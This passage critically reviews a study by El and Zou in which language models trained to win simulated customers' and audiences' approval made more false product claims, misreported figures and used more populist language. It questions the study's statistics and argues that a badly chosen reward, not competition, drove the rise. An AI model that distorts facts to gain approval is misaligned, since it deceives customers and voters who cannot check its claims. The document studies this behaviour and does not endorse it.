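One trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description did not mention the material. Another reported 80 deaths in a bombing when the article gave at least 78. El and Zou also checked for populist language in speeches and encouragement of dangerous acts in posts. Across both training methods, problems became more common in 18 of 20 comparisons. Both exceptions involved Llama's social media posts, which contained fewer unsupported figures after training.

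Many of the increases are small. Llama's misrepresentation rose by about three pitches in 1,024, less than the variation between repeated checks of the untrained model. The abstract also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods. The method with the 6.3-point gain raised misrepresentation by only 5.7%.

El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Misrepresentation and populist language still increased, by 18% and 19% on average. Unsupported figures in speeches did not change on average, and encouragement of dangerous acts fell slightly.

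The trained models' persuasiveness carried over to people. In 925 choices between product descriptions, human participants preferred the trained Llama model's version 56% of the time. The significance test overstates the certainty of this result because it treated all 925 choices as independent, although they came from 38 people judging 49 pairs. The experiment also did not show whether false claims caused the preference.

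### Relative advantage or a bad reward?

Every simulated customer in the experiment must buy exactly one product, so one seller's gain is another's loss. A trained Llama model facing an untrained one wins about 56 of every 100 customers. If both sellers train, they should get about 50 each, as they did before, but with more false claims in their pitches. When El and Zou set models trained by the two methods against each other, the models split the choices almost evenly. Similarly, trees competing for light can all grow taller without getting more of it.

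But El and Zou did not measure a loss in total sales. The number of sales was fixed, and the simulated customers never discovered that a claim was false. For the sellers to face a prisoner's dilemma, training would have to hurt them both, for instance by making customers wary of all pitches. If each seller then lost two sales, both would have 48 customers instead of 50, but a seller who stopped training alone would have even fewer.

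The training needs no rival company, since it compared each model's messages only with one another. The increase in false claims could therefore come from a poorly chosen reward that counts approval from an audience unable to check the facts. A monopolist who trained a model on customers' ratings might get the same result. El and Zou did not test this, so their experiment is better evidence that the reward was bad than that competition caused harm.

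Competition may matter more when somebody tries to correct the reward. A monopolist could penalise false claims and keep its customers, but a seller who did so alone might lose some to less honest rivals. A rule that applies to all sellers avoids this problem. OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which lets customers train its models further, rejected El and Zou's election data as unsafe but accepted their sales and social media data.
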